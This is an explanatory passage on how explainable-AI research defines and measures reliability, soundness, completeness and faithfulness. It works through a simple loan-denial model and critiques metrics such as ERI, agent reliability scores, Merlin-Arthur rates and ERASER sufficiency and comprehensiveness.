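Reliability is also hard to measure in practice, because counting how often an explanation is true requires knowing the truth, and with most neural networks nobody does. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem and propose robustness as a partial answer. They draw on the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several imperfect methods with different weaknesses agree, their agreement is unlikely to come from any one method's weakness.

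Schuster and Boge first want each XAI method to give consistent explanations across related cases. They then want different methods to produce the same explanation in comparable contexts. They don't think consistency within one method is enough for trust, and they accept that all the methods might agree and still be wrong.

Suppose two programs test each fact in the loan model by removing it and checking whether the score changes. For the applicant in the running example, removing either A or B changes nothing, because the other is still there. Removing C, the missed payment, lowers the score to 0.6. Both programs would report the missed payment as the only reason for the denial. Yet an applicant with the same debts and no missed payment would score 0.6 and still be turned down. The programs agree because they share a weakness, so the second adds almost no evidence. Before relying on agreement,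 an auditor should find out whether the methods could fail in the same way.

### When stability and truth come apart

Many XAI researchers use "reliability" to mean explanation stability, which is how little an explanation changes across repeated runs or across small input changes that don't affect the model's reasons. This is close to how psychologists use the word, and reliability in either sense doesn't guarantee truth.

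Two methods might explain the same applicant's score in different ways. The first picks A or B at random and adds C, so half its letters name A and C and half name B and C. Either pair is enough to produce the score of 0.9, so both letters are equally accurate, but the method is unstable. An applicant who asks for a second copy may get a different reason and understandably conclude that the bank is making things up. The second method always names D, so it is perfectly stable even though its explanation is always false.

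The bank could make the first method stable by fixing its random seed, the number that starts the random choices. Every copy of the letter would then read "A and C". The applicant would have one less reason to complain but would know no more about how the model works. A letter that read "either A or B, together with C" would be better, because it is stable and complete about the debts.

An explanation can be right to change even when the score stays the same. An applicant with only A and C scores 0.9, and so does an applicant with only B and C, but the explanation "A and C" would be false of the second applicant. Anyone testing for stability therefore needs to vary facts that don't affect the reasons, such as D, rather than just any facts that leave the score unchanged.

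Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this kind in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added a constant to the input data in a way that had no effect on the model, and found that many saliency methods then gave incorrect attributions. They proposed a requirement called input invariance: a saliency method should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does.

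Such a shift can make an explanation misleading. One simple way to attribute a score is to multiply each input by how strongly the score responds to it. Suppose the bank codes a missed payment as 1 and no missed payment as 0. An applicant with no missed payment gets 0.3 × 0 = 0 for C. Then a programmer changes the codes to 2 and 1, and subtracts 0.3 inside the model to keep every score the same. The same applicant now gets 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for C, so a missed payment that never happened counts against them in the explanation.

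Input invariance is stricter than stability because it compares the explanation with the model. The method that always names D would pass when the codes changed, but it would fail if a tester changed something the model does respond to, such as C, and the explanation stayed the same.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tried to turn reliability in the sense of stability into a number. They start from four axioms, which they present as requirements for any reliable explanation:

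- It should change little when the input changes slightly.
- It should treat features that carry the same information, such as a height in inches and in centimetres, consistently.
- It should evolve smoothly when engineers retrain or update the model without much effect on its predictions.
- It should hold up under mild shifts in the data.

For each kind of change, they calculate the average distance between the original explanation and the new ones, which they call drift. The Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI, is then

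ERI = 1 / (1 + drift)

The score is 1 for an explanation that never changes and approaches 0 as drift grows. Another version for sequential data measures drift from one time step to the next.

We can apply the same formula to the two loan methods by treating a repeat run as the change. Suppose the random method gives 0.6 to either A or B, 0 to the other, and 0.3 to C. Two runs that pick different debts are √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85 apart, and this happens half the time, so the drift is 0.42 and the ERI is 0.70. The method that always gives 0.9 to D has no drift and an ERI of 1, so the false explanation scores higher.

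The units also affect ERI, at least with an ordinary distance like this one. If the bank wrote its scores as percentages, so that 0.6 became 60, the random method's drift would be 42 and its ERI would fall to 0.02. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed much the same under three different measures of distance, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. A ranking can hold even when the scores change, but an ERI of 0.70 has no fixed meaning without the scale and distance used to calculate it.

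They tested popular explanation methods on brain recordings, motion sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand. On all three, SHAP and three other standard methods had an ERI between 0.50 and 0.57, both for small changes of input and for redundant features. As one would hope, a method that assigned importance at random did far worse on small changes, with an ERI between 0.03 and 0.14.

The results over time are much odder. On all three datasets, random attributions drifted less from one time step to the next than any of the four standard methods, which gives them an ERI above 0.99. Only MCIR, which accounts for dependence between features, drifted less, but its drift is zero by construction, so its perfect scores are not an experimental finding. One published drift value for SHAP is negative, which the definition rules out and which would put the index above its maximum of 1. A buyer shouldn't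 choose an explanation method based on these figures alone, although these problems don't discredit the idea of measuring drift.

The main limitation, which Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that an explainer that gives the same answer for every input gets the highest possible score but is useless. When they tested one, its ERI over time was 1, but the features it ranked highest had no value for prediction, with an R² (the share of variation that a model accounts for) of about zero. A gradient-based method had an ERI over time of only 0.21, but its top features gave an R² of 0.87. They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, but their experiment casts some doubt on whether it is necessary, since the least stable explainer in the comparison was also the most useful by their measure.

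They keep reliability separate from faithfulness and correctness, and sensibly offer the index as a complement to tests of those properties. A low ERI gives the bank a reason to look for the source of the variation, which might be a software fault or, as with A and B, two good answers to the same question.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues recently set out to measure the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability, identified four recurring dimensions, and devised twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

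| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is calibrated, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score |
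| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules, which the researchers acknowledge introduces its own reliability problem.

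Their main finding is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online table of results, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA their ability to tell likely successes from likely failures did not.

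The overall score has a narrow range partly because of how the group built it. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. Robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, which leaves little room to improve. It is also a ratio, so an agent whose accuracy is 17% both before and after the tools start failing gets the maximum score for handling faults. The least accurate agent in the table got 1.00 for this. Comparing a score like this with accuracy is therefore less precise than it looks, and the results for the separate metrics are more informative.

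Outcome consistency shows most clearly what the word "reliability" is doing here. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds has p = 1 and scores 1 for outcome consistency, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails has p = 0 and also gets the maximum score, (−1)² = 1, because its outcome never varies. In Princeton's table, the least accurate agent scores 0.80, while an agent with an accuracy of 71.1% scores 0.71.

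There is a good argument for measuring consistency this way. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds 60% of the time at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. The first is much easier to manage because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else. This is why Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy. But that independence means the measure should always be read alongside accuracy. If a true explanation counts as a success, the explanation software that always names D would also score 1 by the same formula.

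The formula's history also bears on measurement reliability. An earlier version, which appears on Princeton's *Methodology* page, divided one estimate of variance by another that didn't match it. Any task with mixed results across the five runs therefore scored 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no higher than one that succeeded twice. Four readers independently reported the mistake. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36.

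Even the corrected score needs careful interpretation, because it is based on only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success can't succeed in exactly half of five runs. Its average score over many sets of five runs would be 0.2, although the formula gives 0 for p = 0.5. The group thinks the score should describe the runs they observed, not estimate how the agent would do in the long run. That is a legitimate choice, but anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent wants to know how it is likely to do on the next run.

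### Can engineers still use their own definition?

Rabanser and colleagues don't use the engineering definition directly, because they think three of its requirements are not yet met for AI agents. People don't agree on what counts as failure, since an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. The demands on an agent don't follow a fixed pattern, since it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Operating conditions also keep shifting as software, data and users change. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as a working way to measure reliability while researchers develop something more formal. They prefer the word "reliability" to "dependability", partly because safety standards use "reliability".

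Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more optimistic about the traditional methods. They keep the definition of reliability as performing an intended function over a stated period under stated conditions, and argue that engineers can reinterpret the parts that don't fit AI. A failure can include an unauthorized action or an unsound chain of reasoning, even when the final answer is right. Exposure might be measured in running hours for a machine, but for an AI system it can be measured in miles driven, hours spent on tasks or calls to a tool. Retraining a model can count as a repair.

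Pan and colleagues insist that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence holds only for the configuration tested, so anyone who changes the model, the prompt or a tool has to retest whatever the change affects. Pan and colleagues also warn against counting incidents without knowing the exposure. Ten false letters would be far more alarming from a bank that had sent twenty than from one that had sent a million.

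The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually. How soon those are possible depends largely on how narrow the task is. The loan model takes four yes-or-no facts, so there are only sixteen possible combinations. The bank can define a failure as a letter with a false reason, test its software on all sixteen, and state which version and period its claim covers. The engineering definition already works for this system. For an agent that browses the open web, someone would first have to decide which demands to include, and the resulting reliability figure would be only as good as that decision.

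### Reliability as honest confidence

Reliability can also mean that a system fairly indicates when to trust it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *ReFIne* for reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. They call such a model reliable if it assesses whether each step is rigorous and then gives a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that its answer is correct.

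The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model to do this. They first used about 8,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, each ending with a self-assessment and a confidence score from 0 to 10. They had removed solutions with wrong answers, which left mostly high confidence scores, so they adjusted the scores to include more low ones while keeping their order. They then trained the models on 2,000 further problems, most of them hard, rewarding correct answers, the right format, references to earlier parts of the solution, and accurate confidence.

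The confidence reward comes from the Brier score. If p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

1 − (p − y)²

A model that reports a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 if its answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. If its answers to a certain kind of problem are right 70% of the time, it averages 0.75 by always reporting 0.9 and 0.79 by always reporting 0.7, so it scores higher when its confidence matches its accuracy.

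Sun and colleagues report that reliability improved by 42.4% across four benchmarks and three model sizes. The figure measures how informative the models' confidence was. Accuracy stayed at a similar level, so the models did not fail 42.4% less often, as a reader with an engineering background might assume. By this standard, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence does well, even though an engineer would count seven failures in every ten attempts. Rabanser and colleagues would credit it under predictability, which is just one of their four dimensions of reliability.

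The reward also leaves part of the definition untested, because it compares the confidence score with the final answer but doesn't check whether the model assessed its own steps correctly. A model could reach a correct answer through a faulty argument, call the argument rigorous, state full confidence and lose no reward. Pan and colleagues would class that as a failure of reasoning. They would also count a system as successful if it noticed a gap in its reasoning and passed the problem to a person. Under Sun and colleagues' scheme, however, a model that gave no answer would lose the reward for correctness.

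## Reading a claim about soundness or completeness

A vendor that calls its explanations "sound and complete" is using two terms from logic. Logicians define both exactly, but programmers and XAI researchers have adapted them in ways that sometimes conflict. As a result, the explanation "the model denied the loan because of A" is sound in only some of these senses.

### Arguments and proof systems

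An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This argument about the applicant in the running example is sound: the model denies everyone who has A, this applicant has A, so the model denies this applicant.

If we replace A with C, the argument is still valid and its conclusion is still true. But it is no longer sound, because C is false: someone with a missed payment and no debt indicators scores 0.3 and gets the loan. An auditor who checked only that the conclusion matched the decision would miss the false premise.

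Logicians also call a whole proof system sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it proves every true statement of the kind it deals with. Either property is easy to get without the other, since a system that proves nothing is sound and one that proves everything is complete. Neither property comes in degrees. For example, a single false theorem makes a system unsound.

### Missed errors and false alarms

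Static analysis tools look for errors in a program without running it. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues describe how the word "soundness" spread from logic to compilers, where it means that a compiler preserves the meaning of the program it translates. In bug detection, they say, it means finding every error of a certain kind.

Other bug hunters use the word in almost the opposite way. In *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, Godefroid (2005) calls a bug sound if it can actually occur and unsound if it is a false alarm. Both papers appeared in the opening session, "Discussion on Soundness", of the 2005 Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools.

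Suppose a program contains ten errors. One tool gives 60 warnings, including all ten errors, and another gives four, all real. Xie and colleagues would call the first tool sound because it missed nothing. By Godefroid's standard, 50 of its warnings are unsound, and the second tool does better even though it misses six errors. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no tool can avoid both missed errors and false warnings on every program, so designers have to decide which to tolerate.

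Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* reconciles the two uses with one definition: an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. A verifier's claim is that the program has no errors other than those listed, so one missed error makes it unsound. A bug finder's claim is that the listed errors are real, so one false alarm makes it unsound. A sound verifier is therefore a complete bug finder. Smaragdakis adds that the claim often exists only in the user's mind, so two people can read the same list of warnings and disagree about whether it is sound. Both uses survive, and a computer security course at POSTECH (2026), a South Korean university, teaches the bug-finding one, in which every bug reported by a sound algorithm is real.

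The bank's letters raise the same problem. If a letter gives A as the reason for the denial, the bank may be claiming that A was a reason or that it was the only one. Only the first claim is true, because B was also enough for a denial.

### Soundiness

In practice, almost no tool that analyses whole programs meets the verifiers' standard. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, calls it a paradox that users expect soundness and many papers claim it, even though all known realistic whole-program tools deliberately make unsound choices.

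Unsoundness usually comes from a few language features that are hard to analyze. For example, JavaScript's eval runs any text as code, so a tool that allowed for everything eval might do would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Many tools therefore assume that eval does nothing unless they can work out what text it will run. The manifesto calls a tool "soundy" if it handles most features soundly and makes specific, well-understood exceptions for the rest.

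The manifesto asks researchers to state these exceptions openly and to measure how much they matter. Calling a tool "sound except for eval" isn't enough if nearly every large program uses eval. The bank could apply the same rule to its explanation software. If the software gives true reasons except on joint applications, the bank should say so and state whether joint applications make up 1% of its business or 60%.

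Smaragdakis describes two ways forward. One is to measure how much a tool misses, so that calling one tool "more sound" than another has a clear meaning. The other is to insist on full soundness but accept answers for only part of the program. His group's tool gave guaranteed results for about 40% of realistic programs and left the rest unanswered. An explanation system could likewise decline to give a reason when it can't guarantee one, although a bank that must give every applicant a reason couldn't rely on such a system alone.

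### Truth and coverage in explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, applied both words to explanations. For them, soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. Both come in degrees. "A debt indicator counted against you" is sound but leaves a lot out. An explanation that covers all four facts and gives them equal weight is more complete but less sound. (An earlier paper, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, in *Tell Me More?*, applies "soundness" to the user's mental model, the picture a person forms of how a system works, so it is worth checking even when the authors are the same.)

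Their experiment used a music recommender. Each of the 17 participants named five artists, and the system searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for 15 people with similar tastes. It took artists from those listeners' records, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as tempo and loudness. The participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. They listened to up to eight songs, with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

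The researchers varied soundness by changing the explanation of how the system chose songs. The soundest version described the real set of 100 trees, the middle version described a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound described a tree with only one feature. They varied completeness by changing how much other information people received, including how many of the 15 similar listeners they saw and whether they saw the system's certainty and an overview of the whole process. They scored each participant's mental model from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

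| Soundness | Completeness | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best mental models |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly poor mental models |
| High | Low | 4 | Mental models among the worst |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for people's mental models. Participants in the two high-completeness groups mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the system used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups, and 4.6 features that it didn't use, compared with 6.3. But not all extra information helped, as only two participants mentioned the system's certainty, once each.

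People in the groups given higher-soundness explanations had a poorer understanding of how the system chose artists. The researchers suggest that the complicated song explanations distracted people from everything else, and report that the high-soundness groups looked at the overview about half as often as the low-soundness group. But half the people in the high-soundness groups never received the overview, which alone could explain the difference.

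Each group had four or five people, so one unusually attentive participant could noticeably change the group's average. Soundness varied only in the song explanation and completeness only in the other material, so the experiment compared particular pieces of information as much as two general properties. It suggests that people need to see how a whole system fits together, but it doesn't show that designers can safely give up truth for coverage. The best results came from explanations high in both soundness and completeness.

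The participants were also bad at judging which property was missing. Those given sound but incomplete explanations and those given complete but unsound ones both rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete. So the bank can't find out whether its letters are sound by asking applicants.

Later work suggests that a complete explanation helps only if people can take it in. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), participants who received all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who received a summary. When participants could open the detail in stages, they took in much more of it and reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries.

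### Reasons that guarantee a decision

Researchers in formal explanation ask for something stricter than a true statement about A. They call a set of facts S a sufficient reason for a decision if the model makes the same decision for every possible case that shares those facts:

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S

We can check this by hand for the loan. If we hold A fixed, the other three facts can vary in eight ways, and the score never falls below 0.6, so {A} guarantees denial. {C} doesn't, because an applicant with C and no debt indicators scores 0.3. {A, C} also guarantees denial, but C is superfluous. Researchers usually want a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if you remove anything from it. This applicant's denial has two minimal sufficient reasons, {A} and {B}.

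The answer depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. C isn't needed to explain the denial, but it is needed to explain the score of 0.9, which requires {A, C} or {B, C}. A letter that names "A and C" might therefore explain the score well but the decision poorly.

A set either guarantees the decision or it doesn't. We could relax this by asking how often applicants with C are denied, but the answer depends on which applicants we count. Of the eight possible combinations that include C, six lead to denial, or 75%. But in the bank's records of 1,000 past applicants, 300 had C and no debt indicators, and 100 had C and at least one, so the model would deny only 25% of those with C. The guarantee for A holds for any mix of applicants, but someone has to prove it for every possible case, which is easy with four yes-or-no facts and often impractical with a large neural network.

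A formal guarantee also doesn't mean that acting on the explanation will change the decision. If the applicant clears the debt that triggered A, the model will still deny the loan because of B. "Denied because of A" passes the formal test but could lead the applicant to spend money without changing the decision.

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) uses a similar idea to explain to satellite operators why a schedule left out their request for an image. The scheduling program works from explicit constraints, such as how much data a satellite can store. The method forces the rejected request into the schedule, which makes the problem impossible to solve. It then removes the constraints one by one, putting each back only if the problem becomes solvable without it. The remaining constraints form a certificate, a minimal set that rules out the request, and anyone with the solver can check it.

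Khan calls such a certificate sound if the cited constraints together rule out the request and each of them is necessary, and complete if they together rule out the request. A sound certificate is therefore also complete, so someone who reads "sound and complete" as two separate achievements would be counting the same check twice.

Khan's test had three satellites and ten requests, seven of which were impossible to schedule. The certificates cited 15 constraints, and all 15 passed. A simpler explainer, which only inspected the finished schedule, named an irrelevant constraint in two of the seven cases. It also missed one of the causes in all three cases that had two causes. But Khan built the test to contain such cases and used the certificates themselves as the correct answers. Since the certificates are sound by construction, 15 out of 15 mainly shows that the software works as designed.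 The result also doesn't show that the constraints are right. If someone entered the wrong storage limit, the method would produce a sound certificate based on it.

Applied to the loan, the same procedure would look for the facts that prevent approval. If it starts by removing A, the model still denies the loan because of B, so the procedure discards A and ends with {B}. If it starts with B, it ends with {A}. Both certificates are sound and minimal, but neither shows that approval requires clearing both debts.

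### Honest and deceptive provers

When researchers can't give a guarantee for every case, they can measure how often an explanation leads to a mistake. One approach comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier checks claims from a prover it doesn't trust. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness means that a dishonest prover can't convince it of a false one, except with a small probability.

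Merlin-Arthur classifiers turn this into a game between three programs. Merlin picks a few features of a case to help Arthur classify it, and Morgana picks a few to mislead Arthur. Arthur sees only the chosen features, doesn't know who chose them, and can decline to answer. The original version chose pixels, which made it hard to train on large images and hard for people to understand. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, replace the pixels with higher-level concepts extracted from the image. They define

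completeness = probability that Arthur is right when Merlin chooses

soundness = probability that Arthur is right or declines when Morgana chooses

Suppose Arthur sees one fact about an applicant and tries to predict the loan model's decision. Of the bank's 1,000 past applicants, the model would deny 300 and approve 700. A cautious Arthur answers "deny" if the fact is that A or B is present, and otherwise declines to answer. Morgana can never trick him into a wrong answer, so soundness is 100%. But he can't confirm any of the approvals, so completeness is 30%.

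Suppose Arthur also answers "approve" when the one fact he sees is that A is absent, or that B is. Merlin can now get the right answer for everyone, which raises completeness to 100%. But if an applicant has only one debt indicator, Morgana can show Arthur that the other is absent, and he will wrongly approve. If 200 of the applicants are like this, soundness falls to 80%. Allowing two facts solves the problem, because Merlin can show that A and B are both absent, and Arthur can answer "approve" only when he sees both facts. Both rates then reach 100%, and the facts Arthur relies on are sufficient reasons in the formal sense.

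Soundness and completeness should be reported together, since an Arthur that always declined would have perfect soundness and zero completeness. High soundness may also mean only that Morgana was bad at misleading Arthur. The theory behind the method accounts for Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, but Turan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally can't estimate this from data. They use the theory to motivate their approach and do not claim to have measured its guarantee in their experiments.

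Their definitions also count Arthur as right when the answer matches the true label, which for a loan would be whether the applicant defaulted. A high completeness score would then show that a few facts are enough to predict defaults well, but not why a different model already in use at the bank had turned anyone down.

### Attributions that add up

Completeness has a further meaning for feature attributions. Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a case with a chosen baseline and satisfies what they called the completeness axiom:

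sum of attributions = f(case) − f(baseline)

If the baseline is an applicant with none of the four facts, the attributions for our applicant have to add up to 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the case and adds up each feature's effect along the way, so it needs a formula that also works between "no" (0) and "yes" (1). One that agrees with the loan rule at both ends is

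f = 0.6 × (A + B − A × B) + 0.3 × C

The gradient for A, which is how strongly the score responds to a small change in A, is 0.6 × (1 − B). Our applicant has B = 1, so this gradient is 0. The gradient for B is 0 for the same reason, and the gradient for C is 0.3. The gradients therefore add up to only 0.3 of the 0.9 score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path. As B rises steadily from 0 to 1, the average for A is 0.3. B and C also get 0.3 each, so the total is 0.9, as required.

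The axiom is exact, but software can only approximate the average. With ten steps, each using the gradient at its start, A and B would get 0.33 each and the total would be 0.96. The gap of 0.06 is a useful sign that more steps are needed.

But the axiom constrains only the total, so the method that gives 0.9 to the application channel, D, and nothing to the other facts also satisfies it. A vendor could truthfully advertise those attributions as complete, although every non-zero number in them is false.

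### What each sense makes of "denied because of A"

| Sense | All or nothing? | "Denied because of A" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Yes | Sound once the writer adds the true premise that the model denies everyone with A |
| Sound list of reasons, as a verifier would judge it | Yes, though "soundy" tools relax it | Unsound, because it omits B |
| Sound list of reasons, as a bug hunter would judge it | Yes | Sound, because A is a real reason |
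| Soundness and completeness in Kulesza and colleagues | No | Sound, but not very complete |
| Sufficient reason | Yes | Passes, whereas "denied because of C" fails |
| Solver certificate | Yes | Passes, as would "denied because of B" |
| Merlin-Arthur soundness and completeness | No, both are rates | No verdict, because the rates describe many cases |
| Completeness axiom | Yes, apart from numerical error | Does not apply until someone adds numbers |

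A percentage can help a reader identify what "sound" means. "Our explanations are 94% sound" makes no sense as a claim about a proof system, but it could refer to an error rate against Morgana or to the share of statements that an auditor found true. The vendor should say which it means and describe the other 6%.

### Are soundness, faithfulness and correctness the same?

Some texts treat soundness, faithfulness and correctness as one property. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists "soundness/faithfulness/correctness" as a single item, which requires an explanation to identify the true cause of a prediction. A letter that blames D does fail on all three.

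An explanation can be sound but incomplete if it is true but leaves out something important. Suppose a letter explains the denial by stating only that "a missed payment added 0.3 to your score". This is true of the model, so it is sound in the sense used by Kulesza and colleagues. But it is misleading about the decision, because the debts were enough for a denial without the missed payment. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) require a faithful explanation to be both sound and complete, where complete means that it gives enough information to work out the model's output. By their definition the letter is sound but not faithful. Turan and colleagues also require both properties for faithfulness. Markus and colleagues note that other researchers use "completeness" for what they themselves call fidelity.

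Mucsányi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the textbook. They warn that a gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, but that this doesn't make it a perfectly sound account of why the model made its prediction. In the loan example, the gradient of 0 for A is accurate, yet A was enough to cause the denial. Each number in an explanation can therefore be true even when the explanation fails to identify the causes, so a single property can't describe both the accuracy of the numbers and whether the explanation identifies the causes.

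Mucsányi and colleagues argue that no attribution method can be perfectly sound if its reasoning is much simpler than the model's. That is plausible if a sound explanation has to include all the causes. But if soundness only requires truth, a simple explanation can be perfectly sound. For example, "the model denies everyone who has A" is simpler than the full scoring rule and has no exceptions. It is therefore clearer to call an explanation "sound" if what it states is true, and to ask separately whether it leaves out anything that would change the reader's view of the decision.

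The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by spelling out its claim: "Either of your two debt indicators was enough for us to deny the loan. Your missed payment raised your risk score but did not change the decision." An auditor can check both sentences against the scoring rule, and the applicant can see that clearing one debt will not be enough to get the loan.

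## Turning faithfulness into a test

An auditor can check the bank's letter against the scoring rule because the rule is short enough to read. Most models have no such rule, so the auditor needs an operationalization, a procedure that turns a word such as "faithful" into something measurable. Researchers have devised many, and two prominent ones rank explanations of our loan denial in opposite orders.

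### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a program trained on explanations written by people will produce text that sounds like a person's reasons, whatever the model actually did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that convinces a judge that a prediction of reoffending rests on good grounds.

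They conclude that people shouldn't judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Evaluators also shouldn't compare explanations with the right answers, since a model's mistakes need faithful explanations too. A model whose builders call it "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting only the predictions that come with highlighted words, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its predictions.

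They found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and the loan example shows why. Suppose one program reads both debt indicators before applying the scoring rule, while another reads A first and reads B only if A is absent. The two programs always give the same applicant the same score, so the first assumption implies that they use the same reasoning process. But the second program never reads B for our applicant. "Because of A" therefore describes exactly how the second program reached its score, but omits that the first program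 also read B. The assumption of independence fails as well, because B adds nothing once A is present.

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case that broke one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model and will differ from it somewhere, so a determined critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and where. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

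This is sensible advice for large models, though a model with sixteen possible inputs can be explained exactly. But grading faithfulness requires a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left others to design.

### Three measures of one denial

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Comparing a model's rationale with the marked passages tests plausibility. To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete text and see what happens to the probability of the model's original answer. If s(x) is that probability, or another score that supports the output, and R is the rationale, then

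sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Lower sufficiency is better because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the score. Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the score depended on the rationale.

For the loan, we can use the risk score as s and treat a removed fact as absent. If we keep only A, the score is 0.6, so the sufficiency of {A} is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If we remove A, the score stays at 0.9 because B is still there, so its comprehensiveness is 0. The other rationales work the same way:

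| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.3 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {A, B} | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0.9 |

{A} is more faithful than {C} by sufficiency and less faithful by comprehensiveness. The same happens with {A, C} and {A, B}. The arithmetic is right, but the two formulas test different claims. A alone accounts for most of the score, but the score would not have been lower without A.

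The conflict comes from the overlap between A and B. If every fact added a fixed amount to the score, whatever a rationale contributed when kept would be exactly what the model lost when someone removed it. Then

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with everything removed)

and the two measures would always agree on the ranking. For our applicant the right-hand side is 0.9. {C} and {A, B} do add up to 0.9, but {A} and {A, C} add up to only 0.3, because they separate the two debts. An auditor who has calculated both measures can use this sum as a cheap warning that the rationale interacts with facts it leaves out.

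The table also shows that a rationale can do well just by being long, since naming every fact gets the best possible result on both measures. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

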